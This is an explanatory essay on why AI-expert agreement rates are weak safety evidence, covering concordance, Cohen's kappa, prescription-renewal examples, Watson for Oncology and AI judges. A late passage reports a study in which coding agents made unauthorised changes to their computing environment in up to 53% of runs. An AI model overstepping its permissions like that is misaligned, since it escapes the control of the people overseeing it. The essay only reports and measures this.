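# Why Agreement with Expert Decisions Is a Weak Safety Metric for Deploying AI

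## What an agreement rate measures

An agreement rate is the share of cases in which an AI system reaches the same decision as a human expert. Medical papers usually call it concordance. Developers of systems that renew prescriptions, remove social media posts or sort legal documents often publish such a rate, and readers tend to take it as evidence of safety. The rate matters most when someone proposes letting the system decide without a human. Suppose a company reports that its AI matches doctors on 97% of prescription renewals, and asks a regulator to let the system renew prescriptions on its own. The regulator needs to know how many patients would keep receiving a drug they should have stopped taking, and how badly it would harm them. With the same 97% agreement rate, the number of such patients could be close to zero or very large.

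### Four steps to a percentage

To calculate its 97%, the company first samples some cases, and the sample may include few of the difficult or dangerous requests that the system will receive in use. An expert then decides each case, and the company compares the AI's output with that decision, called the reference label. The expert may be wrong or may have seen the AI's answer beforehand. Next, the company applies a rule for what counts as a match, and if the rule is loose, real differences count as matches. Finally, the company averages the matches, which gives a trivial mismatch the same weight as a lethal one.

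The reference standard is the procedure that produces the labels. The labels can come from a single reviewer, a panel, or what later happened to the patient.

Doctronic, whose AI interviews patients by text chat, has published enough about one of its figures for a reader to follow it through all four steps. Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matches human clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. Doctronic writes on its web page *Prescription refills* that clinicians "agreed with" its treatment plans at that rate. The figure comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* by Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025), all of whom own equity in the company.

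The sample was 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. The most common complaints were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. In each visit, the AI took the patient's history and wrote a note with a diagnosis and a plan, which is a different task from renewing a standing prescription. A clinician received the note before seeing the patient by video, so the reference label came from someone who already had the AI's answer.

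A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, then compared the two sets of notes. The agreement rate was 81% when the AI's first diagnosis had to match the clinician's, and 95.4% when any of its top four could match. For treatment plans, which only had to be compatible, the rate was 99.2%, the figure Doctronic advertises. GPT-4 inferred this agreement from the notes, and nobody asked the clinicians whether they agreed with the AI's plans. The choice of rule matters as much in larger samples. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that clinicians in 102,059 virtual primary care visits chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time, but its top-ranked diagnosis only 60.9% of the time.

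Hayat and colleagues print a few of the paired notes in an appendix. In one pair, the AI ranked a viral sore throat first and wanted a strep test before any antibiotic, while the clinician diagnosed strep and decided to treat it. The language model judging the pairs classed these treatment plans as concordant. In another, the AI and the clinician both wanted an endoscopy for a man who had trouble swallowing, and the model classed the plans as discordant. Two examples prove little about 500 judgements, but they show how much the 99.2% depends on the judge. Only four pairs in the sample counted as mismatches on treatment, and Hayat and colleagues report that none of the four carried an immediate or high risk of harm.

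### The two-by-two table

Most of the measures in this field come from one small table. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI and a doctor each review 1,000 prescription renewal requests. Each either renews the prescription or holds it, which means refusing the request or sending it for a closer look. A hazard case is a request that should be held because routine renewal could do harm. For now, the doctor's decisions determine which requests count as hazard cases.

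| | Doctor holds | Doctor renews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI holds | 20 (a) | 10 (b) | 30 |
| AI renews | 20 (c) | 950 (d) | 970 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The letters give the formulas:

- The agreement rate is (a + d) / (a + b + c + d), the two cells where both parties did the same thing over everything. Here it is 970 / 1,000, or 97%.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that belong to a given class. For hazard cases it is (a + c) / (a + b + c + d), which comes to 4%.
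- Sensitivity, which people who work on document search call recall, is the share of hazard cases that the AI catches: a / (a + c), or 20 out of 40. The miss rate is the other half.
- Specificity is the share of routine cases that the AI correctly treats as routine: d / (b + d), or 950 out of 960, about 99%.

So an AI that matches the doctor 97% of the time can renew half of the prescriptions that the doctor would have held. A more cautious system might hold 38 of the 40 hazard cases and also hold 28 routine requests needlessly. It would disagree with the doctor 30 times in 1,000, as often as the first system, so its agreement rate would also be 97%, but its sensitivity would be 95%. A regulator can tell the two systems apart if the company hands over the table, but not if it hands over only the agreement rate.

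Sensitivity and specificity are only as reliable as the labels in the columns. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) therefore reserves both terms for comparisons with the best available method of establishing the truth. If the columns record one doctor's opinion, the same arithmetic supports a weaker claim, and a sensitivity of 50% means only that the AI held half of what that doctor held.

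### Agreement, correctness and harm

A single percentage makes it easy to confuse whether the AI matches the expert, whether the AI is correct, and whether acting on its decisions causes harm. The table shows exactly how often the AI matched the expert in the sample.

Judging whether a decision was correct requires information outside the table. Suppose eight of the 950 requests that both the AI and the doctor renewed came from patients whose latest blood test ruled out the drug, and neither noticed. All eight would be counted in cell d and raise the agreement rate. The rate can also fall when the AI gives better advice than the clinician. Hayat and colleagues describe a woman with flank pain who had finished an antibiotic for a urinary infection a week earlier. The clinician advised ibuprofen and watching for further symptoms, while the AI recommended urine tests and a scan. The agreement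 rate counts this case against the AI, even though the physician who later reviewed both notes preferred the AI's.

That physician reviewed 97 pairs in which the language model had found different first diagnoses. The physician judged the AI's note better in 35 pairs and the clinician's better in 9. In another 36, the diagnoses were the same but worded differently, and in 17 the physician could not tell. The reviewer could easily recognise which notes the AI had written, which weakens this evidence in the AI's favour. The review also left out the pairs that matched, so it did not count mistakes that the AI and the clinician shared. The paper states that its findings "show agreement, not accuracy" and that the study did not follow up what happened to the patients.

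The distinction also applies outside medicine. In *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) draw it for AI systems that grade the output of other AI systems. They argue that agreement statistics measure how consistently two parties label the same items, whereas anyone choosing a grader wants to know how accurate it is against the truth.

Some wrong decisions do much more harm than others. Among the 20 requests that the AI renewed and the doctor would have held, one might be for a skin cream that the patient no longer needs, and another for a blood thinner for a patient who has started to bleed. The ten needless holds can also do harm if someone runs out of heart medication while the request waits in a queue. Measuring harm therefore means weighing each error by its consequences and comparing the total with what would have happened without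 the AI.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) describes a medical benchmark along these lines. It uses 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take across them. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale for the harm of taking it when it was inappropriate and the harm of omitting it when it was needed. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it so. Following the AI systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A matching rule that compares only diagnoses would miss most of those omissions, because a plan can name the right disease but leave out a test the patient needs.

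Doing nothing, however, carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of the same cases, more than any AI that Wu and colleagues evaluated. A regulator who rejects an imperfect system therefore does not necessarily make patients safer, particularly where they wait a long time for a specialist. These findings are experts' ratings of written plans, not patient outcomes, but they make the severity of errors explicit so that a regulator can debate it.

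### Why developers report it anyway

Agreement is easy to measure because the expert's decision often already exists. A doctor has seen the patient or a moderator has handled the post, so the developer only has to run the AI on the same case. Hayat and colleagues needed one week's visits and a language model to compare the notes. Learning whether the patients got better would have required finding them again weeks later and working out how much of the recovery was due to the treatment.

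Few developers measure what happens to patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They found 34 devices with registered trials, and three that had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Their search relied heavily on trial numbers printed in FDA summaries and must have missed some work. Still, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, also found three, out of 691 devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues attribute the shortage largely to money, because investors reward start-ups for regulatory clearance, while long trials are expensive and bring in little revenue soon. Most of these devices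 read scans, and their makers usually report accuracy against a reference standard, which is better evidence than agreement alone, but they too are reluctant to follow patients.

Another, more respectable reason to measure agreement is that the right answer in medicine is sometimes ambiguous, which is why Hayat and colleagues say they chose concordance. Two good doctors can treat the same sore throat differently and both be within accepted practice. When nobody can say which decision was correct, a competent professional's decision may be the only available comparison.

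An agreement rate is also easy to understand. People can read 97% like an exam mark, and an official can put it in a press release without explaining sensitivity. Utah began a pilot of AI prescription renewals after Doctronic's results impressed the state's Department of Commerce, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported. The state has since invited its medical board to judge the system by concordance and by how often it passes cases to a human, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

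### What the figure is good for

Very low agreement is a reason to investigate. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, which hospitals in several countries adopted to recommend cancer treatments. It matched clinicians' decisions 33% of the time in Denmark, and 12% of the time for stomach cancer in China. Those rates don't show whether the software or the local doctors were wrong, but disagreement that large needs explaining, and no hospital should let such a system act alone until someone has explained it.

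The disagreements between an AI and experts are often more informative than the agreement rate. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) reviews comparisons of AI with tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists decide a cancer patient's treatment together. It treats agreement as a benchmark for comparing models and finding where an AI and a board disagree. In one study it cites, of 179 patients with stage II colon cancer, the AI agreed with the board 70.4% of the time when choosing among three options, and 91.1% when choosing only whether to give further treatment. In most of the disagreements, the AI recommended heavier treatment than the board, a pattern that developers and regulators can act on.

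The value of a high agreement rate depends on what determines the right answer. In some tasks accepted practice determines it, so matching the standard is close to being correct. *Multidimensional Evaluation of Guideline-Based Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses in Traditional Chinese* compared AI answers about Ménière's disease, an inner ear disorder, with a published clinical guideline. Only one of the 51 answers contradicted the guideline. That answer recommended a treatment the guideline advises against and cited the guideline in support. Overall, this is a good result and some evidence of how well the systems reproduce the guideline.

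*Artificial intelligence advancements for orthopaedic clinical reasoning* used the answer most clinicians had picked on a question website as its standard. The researchers warn that the popular answer may be suboptimal or reflect regional habits. The agreement rate here measures how often the AI gives the majority answer, which indicates competence fairly well on easy questions but poorly on hard ones.

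Renewing a prescription involves both facts and judgement. Doctors can look up whether a required blood test is out of date, and a system that agrees with them on this is very probably right. But deciding whether a patient's new tiredness is a side effect of the drug takes judgement, and doctors will differ. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to Utah's medical licensing board that agreement rates "standing alone" do not establish that a tool is safe to use independently. It wants evaluators to also check whether the system misses clinically significant problems, whether it wrongly approves or denies refills, and whether some groups of patients fare worse than others.

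## How routine cases inflate agreement

In most prescription renewals, the patient is stable, the dose is right, and almost any doctor would approve the request. An AI that approves these requests can reach a high agreement rate even if it mishandles the dangerous ones, because there are too few of them to lower the average much.

### Three systems that agree 97% of the time

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 renewal requests, of which 30 are hazard cases, a base rate of 3%. To rule out expert error, suppose also that the expert holds exactly those 30. System A renews everything. System B holds 20 of the 30 hazard cases and needlessly holds 20 routine requests. System C holds all 30 hazard cases and needlessly holds 30 routine requests.

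| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard cases held, out of 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Routine requests held, out of 970 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Disagreements with the expert | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Agreement rate | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Specificity | 100% | 98% | 97% |

System A's 30 disagreements leave patients on a drug that someone should have stopped or checked, while System C's make patients wait while someone reviews a request that was fine. A simple rule that approves every request would produce the same results as System A, without any AI.

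The AI and the expert agree when both hold a hazard case or both renew a routine request. Adding the two gives the general formula:

agreement = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

System B's agreement rate is 0.03 × 0.667 + 0.97 × 0.979, or 0.02 + 0.95. Sensitivity has only 3% of the weight, and specificity has the other 97%. Catching all the hazard cases instead of none adds three percentage points to the agreement rate, and needlessly holding 30 of the 970 routine requests cancels that gain.

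A system that renews every request agrees with experts on all but the hazard cases. If one request in 1,000 is a hazard case, that system scores 99.9% agreement. A reader who doesn't know how common hazard cases are therefore can't tell whether a developer's 97% is better than renewing everything.

A reader who knows the base rate of hazard cases can work out the worst case, in which every disagreement is a missed hazard case. Sensitivity is then 1 − (1 − agreement) / base rate, or zero if that is negative. With 99% agreement and a base rate of 3%, there are 10 disagreements in 1,000 requests, so the system must have caught at least 20 of the 30 hazard cases. If the base rate is 1%, there are only 10 hazard cases, and the system may have missed them all.

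The same system's agreement rate also changes with the choice of test cases. If hazard cases made up half of the test set, System A would score 50%, System B 82% and System C 98%. A regulator can use a hazard-rich test to tell the systems apart, but estimating performance on ordinary requests then requires reweighting the results. A developer can obscure the differences, deliberately or not, by leaving difficult requests out of the sample.

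### Cohen's kappa

Two parties who both renew nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the patient. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) describes it as the most commonly used index of agreement between two raters.

The calculation starts by imagining that both parties decide by lottery but keep their own overall rates. The expert holds 3% of requests and System B holds 4%. By chance, both would hold the same request 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.12% of the time, and both would renew it 0.97 × 0.96 = 93.12% of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 93.24%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that the two parties covered:

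kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For System B, kappa is (0.97 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.56. System C holds 6% of requests, which lowers chance agreement to 91.36% and gives a kappa of about 0.65. System A never holds anything, so its chance agreement is 97%, the same as its actual agreement, and its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and a negative value means the parties agreed less often than expected by chance.

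Kappa therefore identifies the rubber stamp, which is a large improvement on the agreement rate. It is less reliable for ranking systems that hold some requests. For example, a System D that holds 15 of the 30 hazard cases and no routine requests has a kappa of 0.66, slightly higher than System C's, even though System D misses half of the dangerous requests and System C misses none. System D scores higher because it makes only 15 mistakes while System C makes 30, and kappa does not treat a missed hazard case as worse than a needless hold.

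Researchers often translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, which *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* reproduces, System B's agreement is "moderate" and that of Systems C and D is "substantial". The same text cautions that the scale is only a guide and doesn't help much with the clinical meaning of an assessment, as System D illustrates.

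### The kappa paradox

Critics usually complain that kappa is too harsh. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* notes that clinicians and researchers have long been unhappy that high agreement can come with a low kappa. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the problem in 1990, and it became known as the kappa paradox.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate this paradox with two raters who judge 100 cases. Both say yes to 90 of them, and they disagree on the other ten. Agreement is 90%, but each rater says yes 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is −0.05. Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a second paradox, in which kappa rises when the raters use the labels at different rates. In two more of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, the raters agree on 60 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says yes 60 times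 and the other 70, and 0.26 when one says yes 60 times and the other 30.

The objection is strongest when the system's skill stays fixed. By the formula above, an AI with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity agrees with a perfect expert 95% of the time at any base rate. Its kappa, however, is 0.90 when half of the requests are hazard cases, 0.51 when 3% are, 0.26 at 1%, and 0.03 at 0.1%. A regulator who required a kappa of at least 0.6 would approve this system in a clinic with many hazard cases and reject it in a clinic with few.

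RewardBench is an extreme case. It tests AI judges, which are language models that grade the output of other AI systems. Each item pairs a better answer with a worse one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that the usual setup always places the better answer first. The correct label is then the same for every item, so kappa is exactly 0 for every judge, however good. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the answers, the 21 judges they evaluated had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

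But the fall in kappa also reflects a real drop in the share of holds that are justified. With a base rate of 1%, the 95% system would catch 95 of the 100 hazard cases in 10,000 requests and would also hold 495 routine ones. Only about one hold in six would be justified, compared with 19 in 20 when half of the requests are hazard cases. A doctor who reviews the held requests would notice the difference. Kappa combines this change with the rarity of hazards in a single number, and readers can't separate the two without the two-by-two table.

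### What the alternatives hide

Statisticians have proposed several replacements. The table applies the best-known ones to the four systems.

| | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard cases held, out of 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Agreement rate | 97% | 97% | 97% | 98.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Agreement on holds | 0 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
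| Agreement on renewals | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| PABAK | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.984 |

Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement separately for each class. Agreement on holds is twice the number of requests that both parties held, divided by the two parties' total number of holds. For System B, that is 40 / 70, or 0.57. This measure exposes System A, and the many easy renewals don't affect the result. But it can't distinguish System C, which holds too much, from System D, which misses half of the dangerous requests. Sensitivity and specificity can, provided that one party's labels are the truth.

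PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the agreement rate minus one. It avoids the paradox because its formula leaves out how common each label is, and for the same reason it gives Systems A, B and C identical scores. Reporting PABAK next to the agreement rate therefore adds no information.

Statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 coefficient has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two parties' hold rates. This estimate never exceeds 0.5 and is very small when one label dominates. For System A it is about 3%, compared with 97% under kappa. AC1 therefore stays close to the agreement rate, and of the three systems that agree 97% of the time, the one that catches nothing has the highest AC1.

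Supporters of AC1 regard its closeness to the agreement rate as a strength. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, describes AC1 as reasonable because it is "in line with the percentage level of agreement". Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another index, the B-statistic, for a similar reason. It gives Systems A, B and C scores of 0.970, 0.968 and 0.968. The argument is fair when two psychiatrists nearly always agree and someone wants a number that reflects this. But a statistic that closely follows the agreement rate does not help a regulator who already suspects that the rate is hiding missed hazards.

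Reporting AC1 instead of kappa can also make the same data sound better. In the personality disorder study, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which moved their agreement from "moderate" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* rejects this use of the scale because kappa and AC1 values are not comparable.

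Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, report PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa because of the paradox. They asked two annotators to compare 100 pairs of AI answers that differed only slightly in quality. The annotators agreed on 96 pairs, with an AC1 of 0.958, but they both preferred the answer that the researchers had written to be better only once. This suited the researchers, who wanted pairs close to a tie, but the 0.958 is no evidence that both annotators could recognise a better answer.

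Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals the agreement rate a system would have if half of the cases were hazard cases, so it doesn't change with the base rate. It is the only single number in the table that puts System C clearly ahead of System D. However, it doesn't show whether a system's errors are mostly missed hazards or needless holds. System B scores 0.82 with a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 98%. A system with those rates swapped would get the same score, but it would catch nearly every hazard case and needlessly hold a third of routine requests. Like the other measures, balanced accuracy also doesn't account for how much harm each error does.

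### Whether to correct for chance at all

Collot and colleagues, who recommend balanced accuracy for choosing AI judges, argue that kappa and related statistics are the wrong metrics because they measure consistency rather than accuracy. They write that "correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known". In the example of the 1,000 requests, the expert is perfect, so there is no need to estimate how much agreement chance would have produced. System A is right about 970 requests and wrong about 30, and anyone can examine those 30 errors directly.

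In one example, the choice between two AI judges depends on the metric. The judges grade 1,000 responses, 83 of which violate a safety rule. The first judge misses 20 violations and the second misses 36, but the second raises 64 fewer false alarms. The second has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), which here means the rate of agreement with the correct labels, while the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best one 75% of the time, and choosing by accuracy did so 68% of the time. Accuracy did worst of the metrics compared when violations made up less than 5% of the labelled examples.

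The best judge in these simulations most reliably ranks AI models by how often they misbehave. Misses and false alarms matter equally for this ranking. If one model violates a rule ten percentage points more often than another, the judge will measure a gap of ten points multiplied by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Balanced accuracy is Youden's J on a different scale. A regulator deciding whether an AI may renew prescriptions doesn't have the same reason to weigh the two errors equally. Collot and colleagues themselves advise looking at the full table and note that safety teams may want very high recall.

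The case against chance correction applies to prescriptions only where the correct answer is known. If the reference label is one doctor's opinion, the AI and the doctor are two raters, and Cohen designed kappa to compare two raters. Even then, agreement on each class is easier to interpret than kappa.

### Measurements from AI judges

Developers now use AI judges to grade safety tests, and researchers check the judges by comparing their labels with human labels. These comparisons have the same structure as the prescription example, with violations in place of the hazard cases.

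Norman and colleagues ran the largest of the recent studies. On MT-Bench, where humans had compared 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers, the 21 judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap of 34 to 41 percentage points to chance agreement, but their own figures support only part of that explanation. They put chance agreement at about one third, because there are three possible labels: the first answer, the second answer and a tie. At 85% agreement, Cohen's formula then gives a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Most of the gap probably comes from the ties, which they leave out of the match rate but apparently include in kappa. The study shows that a judge's score depends heavily on which cases the researcher counts, but it is weaker evidence of how much chance inflates agreement.

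A much smaller pilot shows the effect of rare labels more directly. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) gave 18 prompts to three small language models and labelled the 54 responses by hand. An AI judge then labelled the same responses and agreed with Reynolds on safety risk 72.2% of the time. Reynolds had given the most common label to 79.6% of the responses, so a judge that always gave that label would have agreed more often. The judge matched none of Reynolds's labels on the 11 responses he had marked as risky, yet its kappa was 0.14. With only two risk labels, kappa would have been negative, so there must have been more than two, and the judge may have rated some of the 11 as risky but at a different level.

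The judge also agreed with Reynolds on 88.9% of the labels for policy compliance, but it found only three of the seven responses that broke the policy. A simple rule-based check flagged all seven. The pilot is too small to rank judges, and one person wrote both the prompts and the labels. However, the judge had the advantage of seeing a description of the expected behaviour for each prompt.

Reynolds then tried two more judges. One of them was the only judge to beat the constant label on task success, with 77.8% agreement against 66.7%. The available labels were success, partial success and failure. This judge never used "partial success", so it missed all 11 partial successes, but it still had the highest agreement rate because it was good at the common labels.

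Rare labels also inflate agreement when the rare outcome is a good one. Khandelwal (2026), in *ADVERSABENCH*, had three AI judges decide whether a weak model had failed on prompts designed to break it. The judges voted "fail" 90% to 97% of the time. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the verdicts, with kappas between −0.05 and −0.11, and Khandelwal concludes that these rates are "mostly base-rate agreement". The results for each task were more informative, because the judges never disagreed about reasoning problems but split on a third of the prompts that asked the model to follow precise instructions. Khandelwal compared the judges only with one another, not with humans, so the study can't show which of them was right.

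*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human annotators in reviewing coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Three annotators labelled 200 runs by majority vote for problems such as failing to read the right files or making unauthorised changes to the agent's computing environment. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the humans on 96.5% of the file-reading labels, with a kappa of 0.85, and on 92.5% of the environment labels, with a kappa of −0.01. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 98% of the environment labels, also with a kappa of −0.01.

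Do and colleagues attribute the negative kappa values to the kappa paradox, because these violations were rare. That is arithmetically correct, but the values contain more information. If the agreement rates and the kappas come from the same 200 runs, kappa can be negative at 98% agreement only if the judge and the humans each flagged at least one run but never the same one. Claude and the humans disagreed on four runs, so the humans flagged at most three. Gemini disagreed with the humans on 15, so it must have flagged at least 12 runs that the humans had cleared, while missing every run they had flagged.

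Do and colleagues chose Gemini as their main judge because it had the highest average agreement, and they used its verdicts to report that agents compromised their environment in up to 53% of runs. But the human sample contained three or fewer violations, too few for either the 92.5% or the kappa to establish how well Gemini detects them. Measuring this would require a sample with many more violations.

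## How matches are counted and which errors the total hides

A developer has to decide what counts as a match, and a looser rule can raise the agreement rate by tens of percentage points without any change in the AI or the patients. The best-documented example is Watson for Oncology, a program that suggested cancer treatments, which IBM advertised by how often it agreed with doctors.

### Watson for Oncology

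After its Watson computer won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM decided to build a health care business on the technology, starting with cancer (Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*). Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the program to sort a patient's possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". The program learned those doctors' treatment preferences, not which patients had lived or died, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, published by Scientific American.

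IBM promoted a test of Watson for Oncology at the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Centre in Bengaluru, India. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), several of whom worked for IBM, described it in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*. In 2016 they ran 638 breast cancer cases through Watson, for which the hospital's tumour board had chosen treatments between 2014 and 2016. They counted a match whenever Watson listed the board's treatment as either "recommended" or "for consideration", and reported 93% agreement.

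A critique by Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, sets out the lower figures behind the 93%.

| What counted as a match at Manipal | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Watson "recommended" the board's original treatment | 46% |
| Watson listed it as "recommended" or "for consideration" | 73% |
| The same rule, after the board reconsidered the disagreements | 93% |

The wider rule added 27 percentage points, and the board's second review added another 20. Coiera objects that the paper doesn't state how many treatments Watson listed for consideration. If it listed ten, the board's choice would often be among them by chance, whereas a match from a list of two would mean more.

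The wider rule is reasonable because several treatments can be acceptable for the same tumour, and a rule that accepts only the top category counts legitimate differences as errors. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) also used the wider rule in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, which pooled nine studies covering 2,463 patients. The wider rule suits a program that gives a doctor a list to choose from. But a program that acts without a doctor has to pick one treatment, presumably from its top category, and at Manipal that category contained the board's original choice less than half the time.

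Readers can't correct for the wider rule by subtracting a fixed amount, because its effect varies. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, showed 88 breast cancer cases to three specialists at a hospital in New Jersey. The specialists chose a "recommended" treatment 78.5% of the time, and counting "for consideration" treatments as matches too raised agreement by only nine points, to 87.9%.

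Counting partial matches can also make a poor system look almost as good as a better one. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of such systems for cancer, lists two versions of Lung Cancer Assistant. The version that followed guideline rules matched the recorded treatment exactly in 57% of cases, and the version that calculated probabilities did so in 27%. When partial matches also counted, the rates were 79% and 76%.

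### Rechecking only the disagreements

Somashekhar and colleagues report that the Manipal board carried out a blinded second review "for all cases in which there was not agreement", so it reviewed about 172 of the 638 cases again and did not revisit the other 466 or so. *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test* (Hagen, 2016) covered the team's conference presentation of an earlier version of the results, in which the final agreement rate was 90%. The board had changed its decision in 63% of the disputed cases, or about 100 patients, which accounts for nearly all of the rise from 73% to 90%.

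This procedure is called discrepant resolution. A further review settles the cases on which the AI and the expert disagreed, and the developer then recalculates the agreement rate. Suppose an AI and an expert agree on 800 of 1,000 cases, or 80%. A second reviewer examines the 200 disputes and sides with the AI in half of them. The rate becomes 90%, though no one rechecked the other 800 cases. In general:

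new rate = old rate + (1 − old rate) × share of disputes settled in the AI's favour

The second term can't be negative, so the rate can't fall. It rises even if the reviewer has no skill. With two possible decisions per case, a reviewer who settled each of the 200 disputes by coin toss would also bring the rate to about 90%. If coin tosses replaced the expert's decisions in all 1,000 cases, agreement would be about 50%. A competent reviewer might overturn a tenth of the 800 agreed decisions, and counting those reversals would lower the rate from 90% to 82%. The FDA's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests advises developers not to estimate agreement from results altered by discrepant resolution.

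In IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, the company's deputy chief health officer writes that agreement at Manipal rose after the board re-reviewed its old decisions in the light of current science, and that the rise showed Watson had kept up. This is partly fair, because disagreeing with a treatment that went out of date in 2015 should not count against a program running in 2016. But treating an up-to-date program's endorsement as a reason not to re-review the agreed cases would assume that Watson was right, which the study was meant to test.

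As Coiera points out, the board would probably also have changed its mind about some of the cases on which it had agreed with Watson. It could have checked by reviewing all 638 cases again, or a random sample of the agreed cases. Blinding the second review helps, but does not correct for reviewing only the disputed cases. If the board members knew that only those cases came back, they could also guess that Watson's recommendation had differed from their first answer.

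A later study used a better design. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (2021), Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues from Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, IBM and American universities paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments that the hospital's clinicians had given. A panel of oncologists, who weren't told which was which, judged both by the hospital's usual practice. The two differed in 147 of 313 pairs. Among those 147, the panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 and the clinicians' treatment unacceptable in 47. Both counts include 28 pairs in which it rejected both.

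The panel never saw the other 166 pairs, in which Watson and the clinicians had chosen the same treatment, and the study counted all of them as acceptable. Those cases were probably easier. Still, the panel rejected almost a third of the clinicians' treatments that it examined, so some of the treatments they shared with Watson may also have been unacceptable.

### One program, many agreement rates

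Watson's agreement rates varied widely between hospitals. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, found 26 studies, with rates ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. Even within Manipal, IBM reported 96% agreement for lung cancer and 81% for colon cancer.

Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, give several reasons why such rates are hard to compare. IBM kept releasing new versions, and many studies didn't report which one they had used. Hospitals also entered different amounts of information about each patient. More basically, Watson reflected the practice of one New York hospital and relied heavily on American research, so a hospital that compared its decisions with Watson's was largely measuring how closely its practice resembled that of the New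 York hospital.

Tupasela and Di Nucci studied the Danish pilot, which Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen ran with 31 virtual patients. About a third of Watson's recommendations matched Danish best practice, another third were somewhat similar, and the rest were completely different. One doctor called the advice in that last group "seriously flawed". The Danish oncologists complained that Watson relied on American studies they would have disregarded. They may well have been right, but the agreement rate couldn't show whether they were. Scientific American reports that the hospital decided not to buy the program.

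The New Jersey study weakly suggests the same effect. One of its three specialists had previously worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, and 84% of her choices fell under "recommended", compared with 75% for her colleagues. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

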